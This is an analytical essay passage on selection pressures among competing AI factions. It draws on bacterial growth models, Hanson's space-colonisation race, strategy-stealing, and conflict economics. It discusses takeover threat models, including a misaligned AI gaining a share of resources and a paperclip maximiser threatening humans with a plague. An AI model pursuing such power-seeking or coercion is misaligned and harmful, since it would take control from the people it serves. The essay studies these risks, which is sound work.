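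Bacteria show a similar conflict between growth and readiness for change. Markus Basan and colleagues (2020) grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* at different speeds, then switched it from sugars to a food such as acetate. The faster the bacteria had been growing, the longer they took to start growing again, sometimes many hours. Fast growers carry large amounts of the enzymes that break down sugar, but acetate requires some of the same chemistry to run in reverse. Elena Biselli and colleagues found that slowly grown *E. coli* survived starvation for longer because they used less energy to stay alive.

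Which type wins depends on how long favourable conditions last. Suppose a fast strain doubles every hour on sugar, while a slower one manages 0.8 doublings an hour. When the sugar runs out, both can double every two hours on the new food, but the fast strain takes seven hours longer to start growing, so it loses 3.5 doublings relative to the slower one. Its lead grows by only 0.2 doublings an hour on sugar, so it ends up ahead only if the sugar lasts more than 17.5 hours.

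Crowding can also reverse an early lead, even if the food never changes. Ecologists distinguish between r-selection, which favours fast growth in empty environments, and K-selection, which favours efficiency in crowded ones. Here r stands for a population's growth rate and K for the number its environment can support, not return and capital. Ecologists no longer sort whole species neatly into these two groups, partly because the ages at which animals die also matter. But the basic conflict between fast growth and efficiency is real, and a small calculation shows how it works.

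Let each type grow at the rate

maximum rate × (1 − N/M),

where N is the combined population and M is the number at which that type stops growing. Suppose a fast type has a maximum rate of 100% a year and stops growing at 100, while an efficient type has a maximum rate of only 50% but can keep growing until the population reaches 120. Each starts with one member. After about six years, the fast type makes up 88% of the population. When the total reaches 100, the fast type can't grow any more, but the efficient type still grows by about 8% a year. It draws level after about 28 years and eventually replaces the fast type completely.

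For AI factions, efficiency might mean running more machines on the same amount of energy. An observer six years into this contest would expect the fast grower to take everything. But the reversal requires both types to draw on one shared supply. If each faction had secure territory, the efficient one would get more from its own land but wouldn't displace its neighbour.

An efficient faction can also be insatiable. A faction that wants as many cities as possible has good reason to use energy carefully once energy is scarce. Crowding therefore disadvantages wasteful growth without favouring satiable goals as such.

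Fast growers can sometimes keep their lead by using other people's discoveries. Collins, in *Natural selection and the collapse of economic growth*, simulates parents who differ in whether they prefer many children or well-educated ones. The few who educate their children create new technology, and the types with the strongest preference for large families use it to breed even faster. These types come to dominate the population, and the economy returns to Malthusian poverty. If they first appear after the Industrial Revolution, the collapse comes later, but in this version of the model only ruling out such preferences from the start prevents it. This supports the worry about rare pure expanders, at least where discoveries are easy to copy.

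### What planning changes

A faction that understands its situation could expand while there was room and turn to efficiency later, whereas a long-legged toad can't grow shorter legs once the invasion front has passed. In Robson and Robalino's models, a type that recognises its conditions and adjusts its behaviour to them outgrows every type that always behaves the same way. Some animals adjust their behaviour in this way to a degree. When warming made spruce cones more plentiful, female red squirrels in North America had their first young about 18 days earlier.

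Switching between ways of growing can help a faction a lot if conditions last. Suppose one faction grows by 8% a year in empty conditions and 2% in crowded ones, and another does the reverse. If conditions alternate every ten years, both average 5%. A faction that could switch would grow by 8% throughout, and would still come out ahead if it lost as much as a quarter of its resources at each switch.

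Many species have evolved to switch from growth to reproduction on a fixed schedule. Chu and colleagues find that an animal can do best by putting everything into growth at first, then stopping growth to reproduce. Mammals, birds, most insects and most annual plants follow roughly this pattern. So all-out growth early in life doesn't imply a preference for growth for its own sake, and the same may be true of a faction.

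This weakens the analogy at the point that matters most for satiable goals. The toads, beetles and bacteria show that growth and movement can evolve quickly when there is room to expand, which supports the premise that faster growth changes who holds resources. But in each case selection acts on the behaviour itself, not on a separate goal that the behaviour serves. A planning faction could travel fast even if all it wanted was a quiet city, as in strategy-stealing. If every faction did this, whether on Earth or in space, selection at the frontier would favour the most able factions whatever their goals, even if those goals passed to their copies as faithfully as genes.

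But planning can't remove every trade-off. A faction that sees a shortage coming in year 50 can grow at full speed until shortly before then, then build its reserves. If the shortage might come in any year, it has to keep reserves all along, which slows its growth just as a slow metabolism does for bacteria. Until the shortage comes, a rival without reserves will appear to be winning.

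## Can a faction expand first and enjoy the results later?

Carl Shulman and others, responding to Robin Hanson's model of space colonisation, have argued that a faction can put off what it wants until a race is over. The question matters most in space, where the race could last for millions of years.

### The race in Hanson's model

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) wanted to work out what a region of space would look like long after alien colonists had passed through it. He described colonists who spread from star to star by launching "seeds". A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star with its planets and asteroids, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds.

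Selection can act on these colonists only if they want different things, or sometimes change what they want, and if each colony is free to act on its own wishes. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that whoever lands first at an oasis keeps it, because nobody could enforce a claim to a place no one has reached. Finally, the colonists must have been spreading so long that only the fastest are left at the front.

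At the front, where every oasis ahead is still free, an average colony founds

G = R/(C·A)

new colonies. R is the amount of resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, after paying for its launching equipment, so R rises the longer the colony stays. C is the cost of one more seed, which depends on how fast the seed flies and how well it withstands collisions. A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey, and it rises with distance. R/C is therefore the number of seeds launched, and dividing by A gives the number that arrive.

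Suppose a colony has 1,000 units of resources after 100 years, each seed costs 10 units, and one seed in 50 survives. The colony launches 100 seeds and two arrive, so G is 2. If the next oasis is 10 light-years away and seeds fly at half the speed of light, the flight takes 20 years. These colonists advance 10 light-years every 120 years, or about 8.3% of the speed of light.

They could go faster. If their resources double every ten years, a colony that launches ten years earlier has 500 units, sends 50 seeds and gets one of them through. Its descendants don't multiply, but they advance 10 light-years every 110 years, or about 9.1% of light speed, and they reach each oasis before the colonists who waited. Hanson's condition for the front is therefore

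the highest possible x/T, provided that G is at least 1,

where x is the distance of one flight and T is the time from one landing to the next. Whenever G is above 1, a colony has something to spare that it could turn into speed. So at a stable front, G is exactly 1, and on average only one of all the seeds a colony launches survives.

This is why the race uses up resources. If 110 years is the best anyone can do, a colony that spends a tenth of its resources on art takes about a year and a half longer to launch the same number of seeds. Crossing the galaxy, about 100,000 light-years, takes 10,000 flights of 10 light-years each. The delays add up to about 15,000 years, and by then somebody else has settled every good oasis along the way.

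Hanson's colonists would also put a lot of resources into armour. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving to one in a million. A million seeds with this protection would then be worth as much as a trillion without it.

Hanson's colonists value a position at the front of the race equally whether they reach it now or a million years from now, but they are patient about nothing else. Those who fall behind have inherited their ancestors' preferences, so they keep trying to catch up and leave an oasis as soon as they can. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks standing. The trunks represent resources that take too long to turn into seeds, such as most of a star's light and mass, which a second wave of slower colonists might use later.

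### Waiting until the end

Shulman replied in 2012 with a story about two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lost a similar contest because they spent time on art and friendship while competing. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can avoid this by doing what the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then starting to create happy lives.

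The only extra thing the Eudaimonians' probes must carry is instructions for what to do after expanding. A probe that can build more probes already needs an AI, star maps and a huge technical library, and Shulman guessed that the instructions might add one part in a billion to this data. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, its speed might fall by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in less than four days. A slightly longer gap between two stars would make more difference. Even if Shulman's guess is a million times too low, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

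Selection has limited time to work because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are receding faster than any probe could follow, so only those within a few billion light-years are reachable. If resources extended through space without end, even the smallest handicap would eventually be decisive. A faction that expanded slower than the Locusts by one part in a trillion would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded it long before then.

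Shulman also expected the two civilisations to behave differently near the end of the race. Early on, even a small gain in speed can win many later colonies, so the Eudaimonians might dismantle whole solar systems for it. As unclaimed galaxies run out, they have less reason to do this, and they can keep the last ones entirely for happy lives. The Locusts would still put speed first. For example, they might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, and send the front advice that made it a trillionth faster for a while. If the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and the Eudaimonians wasted little of their half, the outcome would be about half as good for them as having everything.

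Hanson mostly agreed in the comments. He wrote that a faction that controls a large part of the front at the start can control a large part of whatever is left unburned, if it competes as hard as anyone and uses an oasis only once that oasis is too far behind to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Shulman's argument relies on probes copying their goals almost without error for the whole journey.

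Hanson had already described something similar in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter that tries to foresee how some of our descendants will live in a million years. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of them. Those near the front have few luxuries, but a colony can leave a few members behind when it launches its seeds, and selection acts only weakly against this. In the earlier example, keeping back a millionth of the colony's resources delays each launch by less than eight minutes. By the time the front has crossed the galaxy, the colony's descendants are about 53 days late, compared with 15,000 years for the art lovers.

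The members who stay behind can then rebuild. Hanson assumes that sending seeds takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use more than it gains, so those who stay can hold their oasis indefinitely. If they stay at only a few oases, their descendants can resettle the empty ones nearby. The long-run character of a region depends on how often the first colonists left someone behind and what those people wanted, and the race hardly affects either. A faction that liked quiet cities could found one at every thousandth star and still keep up with the front. But it has to be at the front, because a faction that never joins the race has no colonists to leave behind.

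### Strategy-stealing

Paul Christiano made a more general version of Shulman's argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that an AI with goals nobody intended controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred should end up with equal influence, leaving humans with 99% of the total. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor.

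The argument assumes that for anything the AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. For instance, an AI working for humans could make the same investments as its rival and put the money in a different bank account. Christiano considers the assumption a good approximation, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail.

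The failure closest to the selection argument is that people want other things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose an AI has 1% of all resources and humans have 99%. If the AI devotes everything to influencing the future and humans devote only a tenth, Christiano says, the AI could end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. The exact figure is about 9.2%, because the AI uses 1 unit and humans use 9.9.

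He calls this a one-time advantage because he treats people's preferences about the long run as a separate player. The other nine tenths of human resources go to present needs and leave the contest. The remaining tenth can then grow as fast as the AI's resources do, so the AI's share stays at about 9%. Humans might even regain some of that share by taxing savers.

This holds only if present needs take a fixed amount, like the upkeep of a single city. If humans kept spending nine tenths of their output every year and the return were 20%, their resources would grow by 2% a year and the AI's by 20%. The AI's share of all resources would rise from 1% to half in about 28 years and to about 97% in 50.

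Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI, found the phrase "one-time advantage" too glib. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he argued that people might realise, if they thought carefully, that they should have cared much more about the long run. In that case, even a single loss could deprive them of much of what the universe might have been worth to them. Christiano replied that he shares the worry that people won't understand or care about the distant future, and that AI will give them new ways to ruin it. For instance, they might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

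Copying a rival's strategy can also fail when the rival is reckless, because an agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that a cautious agent can't copy. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because he thinks deliberately killing everyone is far easier than doing it by accident. He adds that this depends on technology and could change.

Human fragility is also on the list. An AI that follows the wishes of particular people has to keep them alive, at least until they have worked out what they want. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this weakness and could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague. Christiano thinks humans could go into storage as a last resort and be revived later, though most would hate a world where that was necessary. He adds that machines rely on complicated infrastructure, which might be easier to attack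 than the ecosystems humans need. A one-city faction is similarly fragile because anyone who can reach the city can threaten it.

### Rivals that like the race

In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. In the first, everyone in a race would prefer to slow down. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser that are both burning galaxies to reach the next one would both like to stop, because a burned galaxy can't be used to make either happiness or paperclips. If they can make binding promises, they can agree to burn less. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this, since better technology might make such promises easier to keep.

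The second problem is competition from a pure expander, which Carlsmith calls a locust. Suppose it burns an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A faction that wants to use galaxies later can match that speed only by destroying them too. That faction can't negotiate a slower race either, because burning galaxies is no sacrifice to the pure expander.

Whether this is right depends on what the pure expander values. If it wants to own as much as possible at the end, burned galaxies are a loss to it too, and it could accept a deal just as the paperclip maximiser could. Only a faction that values the speed of its growth, or the burning itself, gains nothing from a slower race. Carlsmith admits that he is cheating slightly by choosing the most troublesome rival, and nothing guarantees that anyone would build one. But he also sees a steady pressure towards such agents, since one that starts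 to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means.

Carlsmith adds some less exotic ways copying could fail. Some factions won't lie, cheat or steal. Others may refuse strategies that cause a lot of suffering, while a rival that never considers suffering uses them. A faction that doesn't care whether its successors share its values might also save the resources that others spend on preserving theirs.

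If agreement is impossible, the remaining option is to prevent pure expanders from appearing or growing large. That could mean banning anyone from creating them, or limiting space travel, reproduction, new technology and weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The authority in charge would need great foresight and control, including over its own successors. People who tried to build a careful version might get a tyranny, or a world that never learns or tries anything new. A civilisation that had restrained itself would also lose to aliens that hadn't, although Carlsmith guesses that there are none within reach.

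Hanson's 2008 chapter argues that while growth near Earth is still fast, a richer and more advanced home civilisation can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth has slowed and enough colonists with different goals are moving away quickly, threats and rewards from home cannot reach the front in time to matter. So any ban would have to be in place before the first serious launches, when people would know least about which goals do well in space.

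Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least when it involves pure expanders. He thinks a world full of them could easily be terrible, but he is less certain than most writers that it would be worthless. Expanders would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, their world would contain many conscious beings.

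One commenter on the talk thought Carlsmith was overestimating the danger. The commenter gave an 80% chance that holding territory in space takes far fewer resources than capturing it, and estimated that letting pure expanders compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. That estimate assumes the expanders would take almost nothing if defence is easy and almost everything if it isn't. When others asked for the reasoning behind the 80%, the commenter replied that places in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so an attacker needs far more than a defender. The main doubt was that the most efficient giant structures might be too slow to dodge an attack.

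The same discussion raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. One participant thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone in our universe could cause it. If so, even a faction with a tiny share could ruin the future for everyone, however much the others had reinvested.

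### How much would a race waste?

Wei Dai returned to the subject in 2026 in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, which imagines a game between two players, A and B, at most one of whom can win. A assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to B's victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. B assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to the other two outcomes.

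Factions A and B each value their own win at 3 and get 0 if both lose. A values a win by B at 2, while B values a win by A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3) and passing is worth 1.5 (half of 3). A can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A (60% of 2), while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins.

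A satiable faction could easily be in A's position. If it expects to keep its city after B wins, B's victory is worth almost as much to it as its own. It therefore gives up control for little in return, on terms that are fair by its own standards, and the insatiable faction ends up in charge even though the two started with equal power.

Taylor's symmetry argument requires the total at stake to be fixed, and in this game it isn't. One reply to Dai was that people who care about the long run care mostly about resources, whose total is nearly fixed. Dai answered that Hanson's race is different because colonists can burn resources to gain a larger share. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted this. As he understood it, a faction could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help.

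Dai posted a language model's answer, which argued that, because of relativity, extra speed takes extremely large amounts of energy. That is true, but it can support either side. The table gives the kinetic energy of one kilogram, as a multiple of the energy contained in a kilogram of matter, and the travel time for a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Energy of motion | Travel time, in millions of years |
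|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001 |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 1,000.1 |

On a journey of a billion light years, going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and saves about 9 million years. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% again more than triples the energy but saves less than a million years. If the first to arrive gets everything, even a small lead could justify the extra energy. But the lead gained from each increase in speed soon becomes tiny, and faster probes also need heavier shields against dust.

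The basic energy requirement is small compared with a star's output. In one second, the sun gives off enough energy to accelerate about 200,000 one-tonne probes to 99.9% of light speed, if none were wasted. If each tonne also had to carry fuel for stopping, even perfect engines would cut the number to about 4,500. That is still many probes for one second of sunlight, which fits Greenblatt's view better than Dai's.

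Another participant, who had studied the question the year before, had come to doubt Hanson's conclusion and gave about a 30% chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources. Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost, and the model would still hold if it were less than a millionth. Colonists may use most of the starlight available during the race, but a star like the sun lasts about ten billion years, so a million-year race could use at most 0.01% of its light. The participant also thought that probes could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two flights. Selection would then have almost no generations to act on, although a race between galaxies might still need many.

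Dai's best replies are that a faction could send more probes, or add armed escorts, instead of sending faster probes. Colonists might also convert a star's mass into energy quickly with small black holes, in which case the slow burning of stars would offer no protection. And if direct flights are practical only up to about ten times the usual distance between galaxies, colonies along the way would keep finding new places to race for.

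He illustrated this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends. A player that spends c while its rival spends d ends up with

(0.5 − c) + c/(c + d).

If both play as well as they can, each spends 0.25, which is half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to spend almost nothing, they would have finished with almost 1 each, so the race wastes a quarter of the two galaxies.

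A pure expander makes the result worse. If it spends its entire half of the first galaxy, the other player's best reply is to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy. The other player then keeps 0.29 of the old galaxy and wins 0.29 of the new one, about 0.59 in all. The pure expander has 0.71 and would start any race for a third galaxy ahead. The other player could prevent this by spending everything too, but then each would have only half of the second galaxy and nothing of the first. If they continued this way through a hundred galaxies, they would have spent 99 of them and each would own half of the last.

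This is the worst case for Shulman's strategy, because the Eudaimonians keep up and still end with almost nothing. It assumes that spending more wins a larger share, however much both sides already spend. If Greenblatt is right, a faction soon reaches the point where another billion probes win nothing, and it can keep the rest of its galaxy. Nobody in the exchange had a firm argument either way. The physics of speed seems to suggest that the waste would be modest, but the effect of the number of probes is unresolved.

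*Space races: settling the universe fast*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests that such a race might be decided before it starts, because if two groups can see each other's resources, the one with more can reach everything first. The report also finds that it is better to expand slowly nearby first, then use the resources gained for fast, distant flights. In Hanson's traveling-wave case, colonists also don't launch until growth at home has started to slow. Control of distant galaxies could therefore depend on who reinvested most at home. A satiable faction that stopped growing once it had enough would lose those galaxies without launching a probe, even if it could have raced well.

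### Which goals can wait

A paperclip maximiser with no time preference can put off making paperclips for as long as a race lasts. It values a paperclip made in a billion years as much as one made now, needs none in the meantime, and can make them from almost any matter left over. The same goes for a utilitarian who counts happiness equally whenever it occurs.

Even a slightly impatient faction would start enjoying its resources long before the race between galaxies was over. A time preference of one millionth per year would be far too small to notice in ordinary saving, but it would reduce the value of the prize to 37% of what it would be worth today if the race lasted a million years, and to practically nothing if it lasted a billion.

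A faction can't postpone care for something that already exists. People who are alive now need food this year, and a city needs repairs. Their upkeep may take very few resources compared with those of a galaxy, so the faction can provide it and still compete to expand. The greater difficulty, which Christiano describes, is that a rival with nothing to protect can threaten what the faction cares for.

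A faction also can't postpone goals about how to behave. If it refuses to break its promises, it has to refuse during the race, when breaking them would help most. A faction that wants to prevent suffering can't wait until after the race either. One of Shulman's commenters wondered whether the probes themselves might suffer, so that running out of energy would be something like starving to death. In the example with one surviving seed in 50, the other 49 would die this way in every generation, and happy lives at the end might not make up for it. A faction that wants galaxies to stay untouched is in an even worse position, since winning the race would mean destroying what it wanted to protect.

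Some factions may not yet know what they want. Christiano's flexible influence is meant for them, and Shulman suggested that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders, with those orders following behind the expansion front. The faction would then have to prevent anyone else from forging the orders. It would also have to launch before it had finished thinking, and a commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that a rush to launch would favour those who think least.

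Satiable goals are often easy to postpone, but that doesn't always give a faction a reason to race. Bostrom's AI that wants one cookie in every large region of space has a reason, because it has to reach those regions to meet its goal. It can travel as fast as a pure expander and leave a small data file at each stop, using almost no resources. A faction that wants one city at home could use the same strategy, but reaching distant galaxies wouldn't improve the city. It would need another reason to race, such as fear of what a much larger neighbour might do.

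## What does all-out expansion cost when rivals can fight or bargain?

A faction with armed neighbours can't put all its output into growth, because it also has to defend what it owns. Suppose every faction earns a return of 20% a year, ignoring wear. A pure expander frightens its neighbours so much that it needs 40% of its output for defence, so it grows by 12% a year. Another faction uses 20% of its output for its cities but needs only 10% for defence, because nobody fears it, so it grows by 14%.

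How much defence a faction needs depends on what arms can win. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this with a formula that economists apply to wars, lawsuits and election campaigns alike. If two sides spend G₁ and G₂ on a fight, the first side wins with probability

p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m),

where m measures how decisive extra spending is. If m is 1, a side that outspends its opponent two to one wins two times in three. If m is 3, it wins eight times in nine. In a settlement, p₁ can stand for the first side's share of the prize.

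Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that under this formula a side that spends nothing on arms loses everything to any opponent that spends anything at all. A pure expander that reinvested 100% of its output would have nothing left to spend on arms, so any armed rival could take everything it had.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a model in which two sides each divide their resources between arms and useful goods, and then fight over all the goods that both have made. If the sides are equally productive and neither runs out of resources, each spends

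m/(m + 1) × (the average of their resources)

on arms. Both sides therefore spend the same amount, however unequal they were at the start.

Suppose one side has 100 units, the other has 50, and m is 1. The average is 75, so each side spends 37.5 units on arms. That leaves 75 units of goods. Since the sides are equally armed, each can expect half of the goods, even though the richer side began with two thirds of the resources. The poorer side has spent three quarters of its resources on arms, and the richer side three eighths.

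In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) explains that poorer contenders have good reason to fight harder, because they give up few of their own goods by arming and can win many of their rival's. In his example, both sides could have had more if neither had armed.

Being good at production makes matters worse. In the same model, suppose both sides have 100 units, but the first makes four times as many goods from each unit. Every unit it puts into arms sacrifices four units of goods, so it acquires only half as many arms as its rival, about 42 units against 83, and wins a third of their combined output. In peace it would have made 400 units of goods and its rival 100, but after the fight it can expect about 83 and its rival 167. The high return that helped a faction keep pace in a peaceful race gives it a reason to neglect defence here.

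These results depend on all output being open to seizure and on there being only one round. A faction would do better if it could protect part of its output, or survive long enough to reinvest it.

### When the richer side wins anyway

The poorer side can match its rival's arms only if it has enough resources. When m is 1, it doesn't have enough if the rival is more than three times as rich. The table shows what happens to a side with 100 units when its rival has 900 and both choose their spending as well as they can.

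| Decisiveness, m | Richer side's share of the goods (it started with 90%) | Goods the richer side can expect | Goods the poorer side can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 468 | 216 |
| 2 | 83% | 564 | 112 |
| 3 | 90% | 623 | 69 |
| 4 | 93% | 659 | 48 |

When fighting is indecisive, the poorer side more than doubles what it had. The richer side neither gains nor loses when m, the decisiveness of fighting, is about 3, and it gains when m is higher. This agrees with Hirshleifer, who found that the rich gain relative to the poor only if conflict is decisive enough.

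Hirshleifer's later *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that rivalry without a ruler can last only if returns to fighting diminish strongly and everyone's income stays above the minimum for survival. By contrast, Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006) finds that groups whose members each decide how much to contribute can keep both fighting and producing even when fighting is decisive. Human armies have members who shirk, but a faction of copies that all want the same thing may not. If so, Hirshleifer's model, in which anarchy is less stable, fits AI factions better.

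The number of rivals also affects whether power stays evenly spread. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models many family lines that build up power over generations and use it to win disputes over resources. Closely matched rivals spur each other on, which can keep them equal, but those who fall far behind lose the incentive to catch up. Competition between close rivals can preserve equality in a small society. Above some population size, equality always becomes unstable, and power ends up with a dictator or a small group. Papazyan assumes that building power faster costs disproportionately more, and that the odds of winning a dispute depend on the difference in power between rivals, not the ratio.

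So the paradox of power is a reason to doubt that two or three factions would drift quickly towards rule by one, but it gives much less reason to doubt this when there are thousands of factions.

### Attack, defence and small prizes

Defenders often have an advantage because they know the ground or have walls. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent this by giving the defender's arms a weight of φ and the attacker's a weight of 1 − φ. If φ is 0.9 and m is 1, an attacker needs 90 units of arms for an even chance against a defender with 10. If m is 2, the attacker needs only 30.

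A fixed advantage like this gives only temporary protection against a rival that keeps growing faster. At a return of 20%, a faction that reinvests 90% takes about 37 years to grow ninefold relative to one that reinvests 60%.

But a large rival won't necessarily spend what it could. Suppose a city is worth V to an attacker, and the defender has built its defences before the attacker decides. With m equal to 1, attacking at any scale loses more than it gains if the defender has spent at least

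V × (1 − φ)/φ.

If φ is 0.9, that is a ninth of the city's value. The attacker's total wealth does not appear in the formula. A faction with a billion times the city's resources still gains only one city if it wins, and it would gain more by using its steel elsewhere. This is the best case for a satiable faction that stays small. It fails if the attacker wants the site for a special reason, regards the city as a threat, or can take it with weapons built for another war.

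Hirshleifer's 1989 paper adds a second formula, in which the odds depend on the difference in spending. It suits wars where the loser keeps something because refuges and poor information prevent the winner from finding and seizing everything. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66 on the fight. The other values it at 100 and spends nothing, but still keeps 6.7% of it.

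A satiable faction would often back down, at least over territory it has no use for. But it might value its own city more than any attacker does, and so fight harder for it. An insatiable rival could learn to take everything around the city and leave the city alone, which would give it nearly all the power at little risk.

### Do others unite against the fastest grower?

According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to unite against any state that threatens to dominate them. If AI factions reliably did the same, a faction that grew fast enough to threaten the others would provoke them to unite and stop it.

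Political scientists long tested the theory mostly on modern Europe, where coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues assembled eight new case studies from beyond modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years and including the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome, and China before its unification. They found no general tendency towards balance. Some groups of states stayed divided for long periods, and others came under the control of a single state.

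The Chinese case shows how alliances against an expanding state can fail. The state of Qin faced six major rivals that were together stronger than it was. They allied against it several times, but each had its own quarrels and hoped the others would do the fighting, and Qin made separate deals to split them. It conquered the last of the six in 221 BC.

Whether rivals unite against a growing power also depends on how it grows. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of European alliances and found that great powers often allied against the strongest army on the continent once its lead was large, but not regularly against the leading naval and trading power. A neighbour's army can march across the border, whereas a distant trading power may even be useful. An AI faction that grew by building on empty land or selling services might therefore outgrow its rivals before they formed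 a coalition.

The eight cases are a small sample, chosen partly because they were well documented, but they show that balancing is not automatic.

Expansion may also weaken the conqueror. The historian Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that leading states take on more military commitments than their economies can support, and that the spending then slows the growth that made them strong. Philip II of Spain, who fought on several fronts, defaulted on his debts four times despite his American silver. Qin collapsed about fifteen years after its final victory.

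This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people remember spectacular collapses. Samuel Arbesman examined the lifespans of 41 ancient empires and found that they fit a constant risk of collapse, with old empires no more likely to fall in a given year than young ones. If overextension built up steadily, we would expect the risk to rise with age. Rebels revived all six conquered states as Qin collapsed, but the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the territory.

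Larger territories also need less border defence per unit of land. A round territory with four times the area has only twice the border, so each unit of land has to support half as much defence. Ambitious governors, slow messages and too many enemies at once ruined large empires more often than the burden of defending their borders did. Copies of one AI with stable goals might avoid the problem of ambitious governors, but messages would still be slow across interstellar distances.

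A slower faction might also attack alone while it still can. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a settlement spares both sides the destruction of war, but that war changes their positions for a long time. A side that cares enough about the future may therefore prefer to fight.

Suppose a faction that reinvests 60% holds 60% of all resources, its rival reinvests 90%, and the return is 20% a year. If they keep settling disputes according to their current strength, the slower faction's share falls to 45% after ten years, 31% after twenty and 7% after fifty. If the slower faction fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning, but the war destroys a fifth of everything, so it can expect 48% permanently. It should settle if it cares only about the next ten years, because its share over that period averages about 53%, but attack if it is perfectly patient, because its share under settlement eventually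 stays far below 48%.

Patience makes factions good savers, which helps them outgrow their rivals, but the most patient factions may also be the quickest to start a war over growth. To avoid being attacked, a fast-growing faction would have to convince the others that it would stay within some limit.

### Taxing the savers

A majority worried about heavy savers could limit them by taxing large holdings and giving the proceeds to everyone else. Hirshleifer saw political redistribution from rich to poor as an example of the paradox of power, with votes and lobbying in place of guns.

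Let the faster faction grow by g₁ a year and the rest by g₂, and suppose the majority takes a fraction τ of the faster faction's productive resources every year and adds it to the rest. The faster faction's share then settles at

1 − τ/(g₁ − g₂).

With a growth gap of 6 percentage points, a tax of 1% a year limits the faster-growing faction to 83% of the total. A tax of 3% limits it to half, and 4.5% to a quarter. At 6% or more, its share shrinks towards zero.

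A small tax is therefore nearly useless. With a 1% tax, the saver would hold most of the world's power long before its share levelled off, and nobody could then make it pay. The majority has to set a high rate while the saver is still small and the danger looks remote. Without any tax, a faction that starts with a 1% share needs about 58 years to reach 25%, so there may be time to act, although a higher return would shorten that period.

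People sometimes respond to a wealth tax by saving more, as the Norwegian households did. A pure expander can't do this, because it already saves everything it can. But it could evade the tax by hiding its factories, moving to unclaimed territory, or paying a member of the majority to shelter them, so the majority needs inspectors to enforce the tax.

Satiable factions ought to support such a tax, particularly one that applies only above some size, because it takes nothing they want. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues more generally that diminishing returns favour cooperation. A forager who finds more food than usual gains little by eating it all, but sharing it may save the life of a neighbour whose help the forager may need later. Vallstrom extends this to artificial superintelligences and suggests they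 may see no reason to colonise whole galaxies. That extension is speculative, and a faction that becomes too rich ever to need help no longer has the forager's reason for sharing.

### What it takes to buy off a rival

A faction can also offer its rival resources in exchange for not fighting. Pure expanders that value the race itself may refuse any deal. For other rivals, the amount needed depends on their attitude to risk.

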